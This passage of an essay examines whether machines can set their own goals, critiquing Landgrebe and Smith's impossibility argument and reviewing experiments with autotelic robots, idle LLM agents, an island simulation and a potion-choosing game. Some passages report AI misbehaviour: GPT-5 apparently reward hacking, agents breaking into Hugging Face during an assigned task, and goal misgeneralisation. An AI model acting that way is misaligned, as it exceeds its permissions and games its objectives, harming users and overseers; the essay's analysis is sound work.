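The gamble is also easy to model. A machine that watched a few hundred rounds could work out that each toss multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, and could then advise against playing for long. It would go wrong if it tried to learn a typical level of wealth, because that keeps changing, but the multipliers stay the same. So a process can be non-ergodic and still follow a simple rule that a machine could learn. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because those lack such regular patterns. Their argument therefore depends mostly on their account of complex systems and little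 on the formal definition of ergodicity.

### Whether people face the same obstacle

People also learn from limited and unrepresentative experience. A child hears a tiny fraction of the conversations in one language, mostly among a few relatives, and later talks to strangers about things that nobody in the family ever mentioned. If learning required representative samples, children couldn't learn to talk.

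Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. "Without any preparation" is too strong, since evolution and childhood are both long preparations. But even if it were accurate, it would weaken their argument, because it would mean that at least one physical system can handle such processes. To exclude machines, Landgrebe and Smith need to identify something that brains have and no computer could have. They can't appeal to anything non-physical, because they hold that the mind obeys the laws of physics.

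Here their opponents cite the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which is closely related to the physical Church-Turing thesis that Fox defends. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any physical system that is finite in a certain sense. He showed that an ordinary computer can't do this exactly for quantum systems, so he described a quantum computer that could. The opponents infer from the principle that a machine could simulate a brain.

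Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the necessary equations and measurements, because someone would have to describe roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This is a good objection to building AI by copying a brain particle by particle. But they concede a lot when they say they don't claim that the dynamics of a complex system would be uncomputable once known. They also give no reason why a machine would need that much detail, when a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without simulating a person.

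They add that a perfect simulation of one brain wouldn't predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one possible course of events. That is true, but people can't predict an open environment either. A simulated person who reacted to surprises as well as the original would be as intelligent as the original, whether or not anyone could predict its behavior.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, argues against the demand for prediction more generally. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing things the way it does, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Two programs can sort a list into the same order in different ways, for example. Rapaport thinks that general AI needs only to perform within the range of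 human intelligence, and that people aren't perfect predictors. Nobody expects human drivers to have a mathematical proof of safety, so it seems unreasonable to demand one from a self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents than they do. The 2021 paper's example of a situation for which nobody could collect adequate training data was a car in downtown San Francisco, where driverless taxis now carry passengers.

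### Whether anybody has proved that no model exists

The argument depends on step 4, the claim that nobody can build the right kind of model of a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith say that "impossible" in their book mainly means mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem. But the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable covers every possible program, including ones nobody has thought of. The book instead reviews the existing types of model, from neural networks to models of evolution, and argues that each fails. Even a thorough review of this kind can miss types that nobody has invented yet.

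Rapaport calls this a missing premise, since the argument works only if there are no types of model besides the known ones. He also found that the book omits some known types. It lists three types of computable logic, for example, but he names others, including relevance logic, which researchers at his own university had studied for about 40 years. He notes that Landgrebe and Smith rely on a textbook on complex systems whose authors think that such systems "are algorithmic". He also observes that, on Landgrebe and Smith's account, a complex system is almost by definition one that nobody can model predictively. In that case step 4 is true by definition, and the remaining question is whether the brain is a complex system in their sense.

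Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine. They say someone might hope that new laws of physics will one day permit such a machine, just as someone might hope for new mathematics that can model the mind, but that modelling the mind would take something even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. The comparison doesn't help them much, because physicists reject perpetual motion on the basis of a well-tested law that covers every machine, and nobody has a comparable law about models of brains. In the paper of October 2026, the authors write that they do not believe the human mind can create such mathematics, even with the help of learning algorithms. They may be right, but this is a forecast about what mathematicians will discover.

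Landgrebe and Smith give another example of mathematical impossibility, a general formula for the motion of several bodies that attract one another, such as a sun and its planets. Even if nobody can ever find one, astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead, because a computer can work out the motion in small steps. A very good approximation is therefore possible without an exact solution, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe language models as partial models of a complex system. They would have to show that no partial model could ever be good enough, which is much harder than showing that no model is complete.

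### Test scores and new proofs

Landgrebe and Smith devote much of the 2026 paper to evidence, arguing that AI models' high scores on standard tests show less than people think. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. Its auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a later test with private code and harder problems, the leading models initially scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on the old one.

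These problems are real, but they don't all skew scores in the same direction. A model that remembers the solutions scores higher than it deserves, whereas some of the flawed tests rejected solutions that worked, which made models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests don't support their own thesis either. They claim that no machine will *ever* have general intelligence, which a flaw in one test can't show.

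They predict that machines will fail if evaluators keep writing new tests and keep them out of the training data, because they say machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a word or a piece of one. Taken literally, their claim about absent sequences was false long before 2026, since a model that writes a birthday poem for someone's pet almost certainly produces a sequence that no training text contained.

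The mathematical results of 2026 are a better test than the poem, which a defender could say only recombines familiar material. In the same month that Landgrebe and Smith's paper appeared, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published the faster method for 3SUM that Claude had discovered. The training data can't have contained the method, because nobody had found it. AI systems also proved other long-standing conjectures that year. Perhaps Claude found the 3SUM method by recombining ideas from its training, but mathematicians also build proofs out of ideas they have learned, so if recombination counts as failing to cope with new situations, people hardly ever cope with them.

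The results refute the prediction as written. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably narrow it to exclude fields with fixed rules, such as mathematics. Their book already treats success at Go as a narrow achievement in a confined setting, and a program can check a proof just as it can check a won game. Success at proofs doesn't show that a machine could run a school or comfort a grieving friend, where the rules are unclear and nobody can check the answer.

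Landgrebe and Smith had made an earlier prediction about this kind of open situation. In 2021 they wrote that machines couldn't learn real conversation from recorded conversations, because these would never be representative. They noted that chatbots still couldn't smoothly book a room or a flight, and called an agent with the spontaneity of a human speaker "unreachable". Language models, which do learn from recorded language, now hold long conversations on subjects that nobody prepared them for. Landgrebe and Smith allowed that a trained model might get through some conversations, but said it would eventually fail in a way that no person would. Models do still make strange mistakes, but if one is enough to confirm the prediction, no amount of good conversation can count against it.

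### What either proof would mean for goals

If someone repaired the Ingenia theorem, it would show that a machine can't feasibly learn, from records of human behaviour, to choose goals even roughly as people do. It wouldn't limit how well a machine could choose goals in some other way. AlphaZero's chess moves aren't typical of people, and nobody counts that against it. Similarly, a machine might pick research questions that no scientist would have picked, and some of them might be good.

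If Landgrebe and Smith were right, the consequences would be wider. No machine could match human judgement in an open and changing world, so no machine could reliably decide what to do about climate change or which question in biology deserves ten years of work. But simpler machines might still be able to set goals. Jaeger thinks a bacterium has goals of its own, though it has no general intelligence. The four-step argument infers that general AI is impossible from the claim that machines can't set goals, and the reverse inference doesn't follow.

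Landgrebe and Smith do make separate arguments about the will. Their book has a section on "intentions and drivenness", and in its opening summary they say that AI systems able to "will" a takeover of society are impossible. In the 2021 paper, they trace intelligence back to every organism's drive to survive and reproduce, and say that we don't know how to engineer that drive. This is close to Jaeger's position. Like his doubts about self-producing machines, it describes what engineers can't do now.

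The same paper adopts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's definition of an intelligent agent, which requires it to sense its surroundings well enough for "the necessary maintenance of life and reproduction". By that definition, something that only answered questions wouldn't be intelligent, however good its answers were. Yet Landgrebe and Smith also say that a machine with the intelligence of an ant would be very useful if people could adjust its goals. So even they can imagine a machine that counts as intelligent while other people control its goals.

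The book's other argument about the will comes from the philosopher John Searle. If everybody disappeared, a dollar bill would still be a piece of paper, but it would no longer be money, because it is money only as long as people treat it as money. Landgrebe and Smith think that a computer's apparent consciousness or desire likewise exists only because observers attribute it to the computer, whereas our own consciousness doesn't depend on observers.

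This argument doesn't use ergodicity, complex systems or any other mathematics. If it is sound, it applies even to a machine that outperforms people at everything, which makes it an odd argument for a book whose main claim is that no such machine can exist. Like Jaeger's view that AI only imitates, it gives no reason to expect a machine to behave differently from something with a will. We would need experiments to find out whether machines take up projects when nobody gives them a task.

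## Experiments in which AI systems choose their own goals

Researchers began building machines that pick their own goals in the late 2000s. They took the idea from children, who learn by setting themselves tasks, as when a baby repeatedly drops a spoon from a high chair without being told to. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines an autotelic agent, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", as one that generates its own goals and learns to achieve them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the function that gives out rewards. An autotelic agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, and then rewards itself according to whether it succeeded.

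### Practising what one is getting better at

An agent of this kind needs four parts:

- a space of goals, such as all the places on a table where a block could end up;
- a rule for picking the next goal from that space;
- a policy, the part that chooses actions, which takes the current goal as an input along with what the agent senses;
- a check of success.

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The first item describes the goal compactly, for example as the coordinates of a spot on the table. The second is the check of success. For a goal of this type it can be

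$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $\varphi(s)$ is the block's position in that state, $D$ is a distance and $\delta$ is the largest miss that still counts.

A popular rule for picking goals favours those on which the agent is improving. Researchers call this improvement learning progress. Cédric Colas and others used such a rule in a 2019 agent called CURIOUS. With $N$ goals, the chance of picking goal $i$ is

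$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{LP_i}{\sum_j LP_j}$$

where $LP_i$ is the size of the recent change in the agent's success rate on that goal, and $\varepsilon$ is a share of picks that the agent makes at random.

Suppose a robot arm has four goals and has tried each one 40 times. For each goal, it compares the last 20 tries with the 20 before. It picks a goal at random a fifth of the time.

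| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Chance of the next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the block | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| Push the block to a marked spot | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 69% |
| Stack one block on another | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 21% |
| Lift a block that is glued down | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The robot will probably pick pushing. Its policy takes in the positions of the marked spot and the block, and produces a series of movements. If the block stops 12 centimetres from the spot and the check allows 5, the reward is 0. The robot can still learn from this try by treating the place where the block stopped as the target, which turns the try into a successful example of pushing a block to a different spot. The robot then adjusts its policy, recalculates the table and picks another goal.

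Once the robot's success at pushing levels off, its learning progress for pushing falls to zero and it switches to stacking. If it starts to forget how to touch the block, it goes back to practising that, because the rule uses the size of a change in success, regardless of direction. A rule that favoured the hardest goal would have kept the robot working on the glued block forever.

In the simplest agents, the designer writes the list of goals, the way of describing them and the checks of success, and the agent only chooses from the list. More advanced agents learn some of this for themselves. For example, an agent can build a model of the images its camera has seen and use it to generate new images to aim for. But somebody still decided that the agent should try to improve. Once the robot has mastered stacking blocks, it can't keep stacking them just because it likes to. So it sets its own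 goals in the sense that it chooses them, but improvement is an assigned goal, and pushing the block is close to being a subgoal of that.

The survey also discusses Agent57, a program that plays Atari video games. At the start of each episode, it picks how much weight to give to exploring and how much to the game's score. Its makers didn't describe this as choosing a goal, and they treated the part that picks the weight as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues observe that if we count that part as belonging to the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its code. Whether a system "chose" its goal can therefore depend on which parts we count as the system.

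### Asking a language model to think of a task

The robot can only pick goals that fit its designer's way of describing them. A language model can describe goals in words, so in principle it can propose any goal that someone could write down.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a loop with tools for reading, writing and listing files, and a file for keeping notes between runs. Before each run, the software prompted the model to state a task. The model could refine or replace a task supplied by a user, and had to invent its own if there was none.

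The model solved its own tasks very well but was much worse at choosing them. Left to itself for several runs, it wrote short programs that test whether a year is a leap year, whether a number is prime, square or perfect, and whether a word reads the same backwards. It also wrote a temperature converter, a calculator and a tool for making up passwords. These are typical exercises from beginners' programming courses, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the model's choices to its training data, where such exercises are common.

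The model also repeated tasks, partly because it took bad notes. Sometimes it forgot to record that it had finished a task, or it recorded the result without the task, and in the next run it proposed the same thing again. A person with no memory of earlier runs would do this too, whatever their preferences. The tasks varied most when the instructions encouraged the model to store the task, what it did and the outcome together. Its choices also depended heavily on the prompt. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones.

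These goals are the model's own only in that it chose them, and it chose because the software told it to. The training text seems to explain their content almost completely, although a first-year student asked to write "any program you like" might well write a prime-number checker for much the same reason. The experiment gives little support to the idea that the model could examine its goals. It could answer questions about a program in its folder when the program was described as somebody else's, but it failed when asked about itself, and it apparently never connected the two.

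Nachkov and colleagues report impressions rather than counts, and their model was small even for 2025. They think it did badly because it had probably never been trained to generate tasks, and that this skill could be trained like any other. Their result is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a machine can never set its own goals.

### Telling a model that it has no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, and told them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's final text in one cycle became its starting note in the next. The model could also save and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered.

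Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the model gave itself a project. These were all three runs of GPT-5, all three of o3, and one of Grok 4. One copy of o3 began by recalling what it knew about how ants find food. Ants leave a scent on good routes, and o3 proposed an algorithm with a second, repellent scent for bad ones. It worked out equations for a simple case and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it went through the steps by reasoning and found four bugs.

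In four runs, the model experimented on itself. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to write to the operator about predictability, but it first read its notes about itself. It wrote that the result was fascinating and decided to predict only the type of action next time. In the other seven runs, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, the model philosophised about its own nature. One copy of Opus moved from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, to theories of consciousness.

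The prompt didn't mention ants or the Ship of Theseus, so these runs are better evidence than the leap-year checkers that a model can choose fairly high-level goals. But Szeider goes too far in his lecture slides, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), when he says that whatever emerges comes from the model. The prompt described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to "proactively choose what to explore", which comes close to assigning it the goal of exploring. It also described the model's own situation at some length, including its cycles, memory and operator, so it isn't very surprising that so many runs turned to that situation. A system that can only take notes and send messages also has few activities to choose from. The operator had some influence too. When Gemini asked what it was for, the operator replied that the point was to see what emerges when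 an agent is free to investigate what interests it.

Szeider thinks that training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the models did. The training would also explain why the pattern depended so much on the model. But each model had only three runs, and Grok 4 showed a different pattern each time.

No direct replication appears to have been published, but a later experiment with a similar starting point had a very different result. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models a folder of made-up public-service records, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's staffing plan. The only instruction was one sentence, which told the model "Do what you want," invited it to explore, or said that there was no assigned task. In 80.3% of 1,800 such runs, the model was idle, meaning that it wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns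 or time. The models read the records in 96.9% of runs, and many then reread them. One copy of Mistral's model was still rereading the introductory file on its fiftieth and last turn, after first opening it on turn one.

Most of these models were weaker than Szeider's, but Claude Sonnet 4 was used in both experiments. In Szeider's experiment, it spent one run inventing a vocabulary for its own experience and another on what it called first-person cognitive science. In Kozachek and Srivastava's, it produced something in about a third of its runs, typically by reading each file once, writing one summary and stopping. The difference was presumably due to the instructions and the set-up. Szeider's software kept calling the model back and told it that it had to initiate all activity itself.

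An idle run also isn't clear evidence that the model can't set its own goals. In about a third of the runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to ask for one. A new city employee who was told "do what you want" might also hesitate to rewrite the budget.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that ran for weeks on the chat platform Discord, using software whose default instructions included the sentence "You have no independent goals". After the researchers reframed those instructions, the agents began posting far more messages that weren't reactions to anyone. But the researchers had also made other changes during the run, and they say they can't separate what emerged from the agents from what the new wording caused.

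Szeider's lecture gives a reason for caution about settling such questions by reading what models write about their own wishes. He and his software gave four models an impossible job, in which a form rejected every entry for a new reason, and had them rate how unpleasant it was on a scale of 1 to 7. The ratings rose with each failure. The models could then use a tool described as clearing their internal buffers and restoring their equilibrium. The tool did nothing, but the ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after its use. A tool with a neutral description had hardly any effect. People respond to placebos too, so this doesn't show that the reports are empty. But when Opus writes that it is "drawn to" a question, the surrounding text may explain the sentence better than any lasting preference does.

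### Thirty hours on an island

In the most elaborate experiment, the agents could do more than write. For *Is this machine playing?*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of a simulated island. Eko was Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7, with a body that it moved by typing commands. The island had hills, a tall pillar called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent stayed for thirty hours. Every hour the software put all the objects back in their places and wiped the agent's working memory, leaving only the notes it had saved in files.

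The agents built towers, climbed the hills and arranged cubes into constellations. One spent most of an hour spelling its name. The same agent mounted the ring on a ledge and threw cubes through it as in basketball, and another time it lined up ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes in the ring's memory. Another agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round on them without touching the ground. Sometimes an agent rested and answered the software's prompts with a full stop.

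Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 agents four one-hour tests, and gave the same tests to 13 new agents that differed only in having blank notes.

| Test | After thirty hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
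| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing anything | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The agents hadn't known they would be tested, so anything that helped them on the tests was a by-product of what they had chosen to do. Twelve cubes make only two towers of five, but throwing the rock hard makes new cubes appear, and nearly all the agents had discovered this. The researchers edited the notes to find out where the skill was stored. When they erased every mention of the trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tests stayed the same.

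An agent's notes could also hurt its performance. One agent had written that placing cubes by hand was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief from its notes. Six agents worked out that a cube flies much higher if they throw it while jumping. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this. An AI model had written that part of the code and added the effect without being asked.

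The tests show that the agents learned. The activities are better evidence of whether the agents' goals were their own. The agents chose them, and no person had proposed bowling or a memorial. Agents with identical starting points also diverged, and in at least one case we can see part of the reason. Agent 12 recorded early on that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and concluded that climbing was "a dead end". Twelve other agents found that this was false. Agent 12 never set foot on a raised platform. In each of 25 consecutive sessions it drew a new figure on the ground, going through a list of what it had already made and picking something that was missing. Its interest in drawing probably came partly from its mistake about climbing. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an autonomous system to form new goals out of its individual history, and Agent 12 came closer to that than any of the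 compiler-writing agents did.

There is also some evidence of an agent examining its goals. Agent 10 had celebrated a juggling marathon of fifty throws and catches. When it later checked the timings, it realised that the cubes had never really left its hands, so it cancelled the record and started again under a stricter rule. It had changed its criterion for success at a goal it had set itself. The instructions in its memory file partly explain this, since they told every agent to mark what it had verified and to correct a belief as soon as it proved wrong.

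The goals had nothing to do with survival. An agent that walked off the edge of the island reappeared at the starting point, and one agent walked off on purpose because it had found that it could "wear" the ring by reappearing inside it. Jaeger would say that an agent with so little to lose has no goals of its own.

The main runs included a file that described Eko as a "naturally curious" character who was easily bored and loved exploring. To check whether the curiosity came from this file, the researchers ran five more agents without it and with almost no instructions, and they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full file to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These agents did much less, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. The character file was therefore neither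 necessary nor sufficient for the playfulness, which most likely came from the way Anthropic trained Claude.

One instruction remained in every run. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the software sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without the message, an agent might have built one tower and stopped. Cloos and colleagues also mention that agents tended to fall into idle loops after a few hours if nobody reset them. Calderonio, who argues that a machine always needs somebody to press its start button, could fairly say that the software kept pressing it for thirty hours. But the message didn't tell the model which activity to choose, such as bowling or drawing.

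The training text explains much of the content of the agents' goals. A model that had never read about basketball, Cassiopeia or memorials would be unlikely to come up with goals involving them on an island with twelve cubes. The researchers argue that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents got better at things there. That is right about the skills but less convincing about the goals, since an agent can pursue a familiar goal in a new place.

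### Choosing which potion to learn

Unlike these experiments, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using a game that 175 people had played in an earlier study. The player is an apprentice alchemist with six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks a potion and guesses its recipe, and the flask fills if the guess is right. The game ends with a surprise test on all six potions.

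The choice of potion is the choice of goal, and the researchers measured how varied the choices were by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of rounds in which the player picked potion $i$. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, and one who picks all six equally often scores $\ln 6$, or about 1.79. Each model played 50 times.

| Player | Picked the same potion as in the round before | Variety (0 to 1.79) | Right recipe during the game | Right recipe in the surprise test |
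|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and then kept brewing the same potion. It filled the flask far more often than people did, but by the time of the test it had usually learned only one of the six potions. A system following the learning-progress rule would have dropped that potion once there was nothing left to learn about it. People behaved more like that system, working out one recipe after another and then cycling through them for practice. An earlier study of the same players, by Molinaro, Colas and two others, had concluded that a form of learning progress drove their choices.

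Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as a kind of reward hacking, exploiting a known solution to collect positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, because the prompt described a game about creating potions and asked each time which one the model would like to create, without mentioning learning. If the aim is to fill flasks, GPT-5 played better than the students. The students' behaviour is the more interesting result. Nobody had told them to learn either, and they earned nothing extra for it, but most of them came to the game with the aim of learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour is harder to defend, because it mostly picked the first potion on the list and kept getting the recipe wrong.

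The researchers tried to make the models more like people. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made Gemini and Qwen vary their choices more, and Gemini then learned every recipe in every run. GPT-5 varied its choices less, choosing the right recipe 99% of the time and repeating its potion 98% of the time. Reasoning made it better at pursuing the narrow goal but did not make it reconsider that goal. Telling the models that they were university students taking part in a study for course credit hardly affected GPT-5 or Qwen, but it made Gemini cycle through the six potions in strict rotation about five times as often as the real students did.

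The people had played on a screen and the models had read a description, which might have affected the results. The researchers therefore had a later model, GPT-5.4, play the original game in a web browser. It repeated its potion 84% of the time and scored 18% on the test. It also played the game worse than GPT-5, because it tended to stay with the same potion and guess even when the guess was wrong. Some of that could be due to trouble reading the screen rather than a preference.

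In the potion game, models choose goals only in the weakest sense, because they pick from a list that someone else wrote. Picking at random would score almost perfectly for variety, so variety alone doesn't show that a system chooses well. The results count against the idea that current models choose goals *as people do*, and the researchers worry about companies and scientists who use models as substitutes for people. The results don't show that models are bad at choosing, since Gemini explored about as widely as the students and learned more. In this game GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, kept returning to one potion, although it had carried a project through ten cycles in each of Szeider's runs. How a model sets goals seems to depend a great deal on how people phrase the question.

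Molinaro and colleagues ran a second game that comes closer to testing whether a player will revise a goal. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each net takes only one kind of animal, and switching to another kind means losing the catch so far, but the offers change, and switching is sometimes the better choice. People tend to stick with their first choice for too long. Gemini and Qwen did so to about the same degree, though the human data were public and the models may have seen them in training. GPT-5 stuck with its choice longer than people did, and Centaur abandoned its choice too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. The players were choosing only which animal to collect, which is a subgoal. The experimenters set the aim of filling nets, and the game gave players no way to reject it, although the human players could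 have quit.

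## How claims about what AI can never do are used in public debate

People rarely mention experiments like these in public debate. When they say that a machine can't set its own goals, it is usually to argue that AI won't turn on us, that people remain responsible for what it does, or that human jobs are safe. Any of these conclusions might be true without following from the claim about goals.

### That AI will not turn on people

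In 2018 Walsh used the claim that machines cannot set their own goals to reassure readers alarmed by Elon Musk and others. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero would never decide to take over the world because that wasn't in its code. He argued that machines' intentions are "always human-given", so a driverless car intends to reach a place only because a passenger entered the destination. He added that even if somebody gave robots the goal of invading a country, stairs or a closed door would probably stop them.

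Walsh was describing the machines of his time. He expected people to one day build computers that exceed us and have intents of their own, and thought we had "a century or so" to make sure those intents were good. His remark about stairs is less convincing now, because a system that can break into computers doesn't need to climb stairs to be dangerous.

Chris Gousmett, a retired information management professional, wrote in the Otago Daily Times in August 2025 that there is nothing to fear from AI, because software has no self that could decide to enslave anyone. He put no time limit on this claim. He conceded that a programmer might build in something destructive, but thought this proved his point, since the AI wouldn't have conceived of it. Perhaps it does, but that doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

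Anyone reassured by the claim that a machine cannot set its own goals is also assuming that a machine will do serious harm only in pursuit of a goal it set itself. Bostrom's hypothetical paper-clip machine is a counterexample, since it ruins the planet in pursuit of a goal that somebody gave it. Stuart Russell makes the same point with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold was granted literally. Francis Kong's column in The Philippine Star describes a call centre that rewards its staff for short calls, so they start cutting customers off. A program given the same target might do the same without setting any goal of its own.

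The journalist Fareed Zakaria, quoted in Common Dreams, says that to cause harm a system "needs only a goal, enough intelligence to pursue it, and enough access". He was writing about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on a security problem that people had set them. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident that August, and its report likewise describes agents that did harm while doing an assigned task. Walsh himself, in Berlin Policy Journal's *We’re Building Technologies That Are, by Their Very Nature, Dual Use*, worried about "flash wars" and about flash crashes, in which automated trading makes a market collapse suddenly. Each program in a flash crash may be doing what its owner told it to do.

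A machine that chooses its own goals is not necessarily dangerous. Agents on a simulated island, for example, chose to build a heart out of cubes in memory of a lost ring. How dangerous a machine is depends on its goals, how well it can achieve them and what it has access to. A person can set the wrong goal as easily as a machine can.

A system may learn a different goal from the one people intended, as the CoinRun agent did. So even the weaker reassurance, that machines pursue only the goals people give them and people can prevent the harm by choosing those goals well, may be wrong.

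Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, describes AI systems much as Walsh does, but uses the description as a warning. He says that they have no underlying motivations and accomplish goals set by humans, and adds that "that is how they must remain". He finds it easy to imagine an advanced AI that puts its own preferences above those of its developers, particularly if they have trained it to believe that it might be conscious. So he can't think that machines are unable to act on aims of their own, at least in how they behave. His claim is about what companies should build, but quoting only the first half makes it sound like a claim about what machines can never do.

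### That people stay responsible

In a column published on 8 November 2026, Kong tells managers that they "must own the why" because the machine doesn't select the target. In Kong's view, they may ask a machine what is happening but shouldn't leave it to decide what matters.

*The Start Button Problem* offers a scholarly version of this. Calderonio wants to help close the responsibility gap, which Andreas Matthias described in 2004 as a situation in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He argues that responsibility leads back to the person who supplies the purpose by pressing the start button. But if the robots in his car factory example improvise a part and the car turns out to be faulty, he thinks it may be too much to blame everything on that person.

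The person who gives a machine its goal is often the wrong one to blame for the harm it causes. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, but if the taxi hits a cyclist, hardly anyone would hold the passenger responsible. We would look at the company that built, tested and maintained the car, because it could have prevented the accident.

People are also held responsible for animals and other people that have goals of their own. A dog's owner may have to pay for the damage it does while chasing a postman, even though the owner didn't give it that aim. Employers are often legally liable for what their staff do at work, although staff can clearly set their own goals. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and Calderonio lists it, along with liability for defective products, among the existing proposals for AI. So people could remain responsible for a machine even if it had set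 its own goal in every sense of the phrase.

It seems fortunate that human responsibility does not rest on the claim that machines cannot set their own goals. If it did, a company whose system did something nobody had asked for could say that the idea was the machine's own, and this excuse would be stronger the less its engineers understood the system. A rule that makes the maker or the operator liable avoids this problem.

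Calderonio mentions the objection that such rules are only conventions about who pays and leave the moral question unanswered. I think the objection is fair within limits, but Matthias's moral question was about control.

Even if machines can only pursue goals that people give them, they can be very hard to control, so the gap could still open.

### That human work is safe

Daniel Dines runs UiPath, which sells software for automating office work. On 10 September, Brady's *CEO of an automation platform explains how he wrote a 168-page book* (2026) described how Dines had used Claude and ChatGPT to write a book about a division of labour in which AI proposes, humans decide and automation executes. TNW's *UiPath’s Dines* reports that he told a conference in Paris, "I don't really see AI coming with the will of itself". He went further with Grzegorz Jasiński of the Polish radio station RMF FM,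 saying that AI can't initiate actions. As an example of initiative, he described an employee who senses that a customer is unhappy and offers a discount.

*The Work That Remains* (Dines, 2026) makes the claim more carefully than the interviews do. Dines accepts that a system can watch a queue and report anomalies without a fresh prompt, and calls this "delegated vigilance", because somebody decided beforehand what to watch for. He contrasts it with a nurse who changes a procedure because of a sign too faint and too new to be on anyone's list, and who bears the consequences if she is wrong. He thinks AI doesn't "originate the ends" in this way. But he also says that much corporate work consists of pursuing goals set by others, that AI will be good at it, and that the positions that need more than this are a small share of any company. So even if he is right that AI can't set its own goals,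 this would protect only a few jobs.

One plan for introducing AI shows how few people are needed for humans to keep making the decisions. In the last of its four stages, routine cases run under audit while a person sets the policy and decides the exceptions. Suppose that 20 people now check 1,000 invoices a day, and that a system learns to handle all but 50. One person can check those 50, so a human still decides every doubtful case, but the other 19 people have lost that work.

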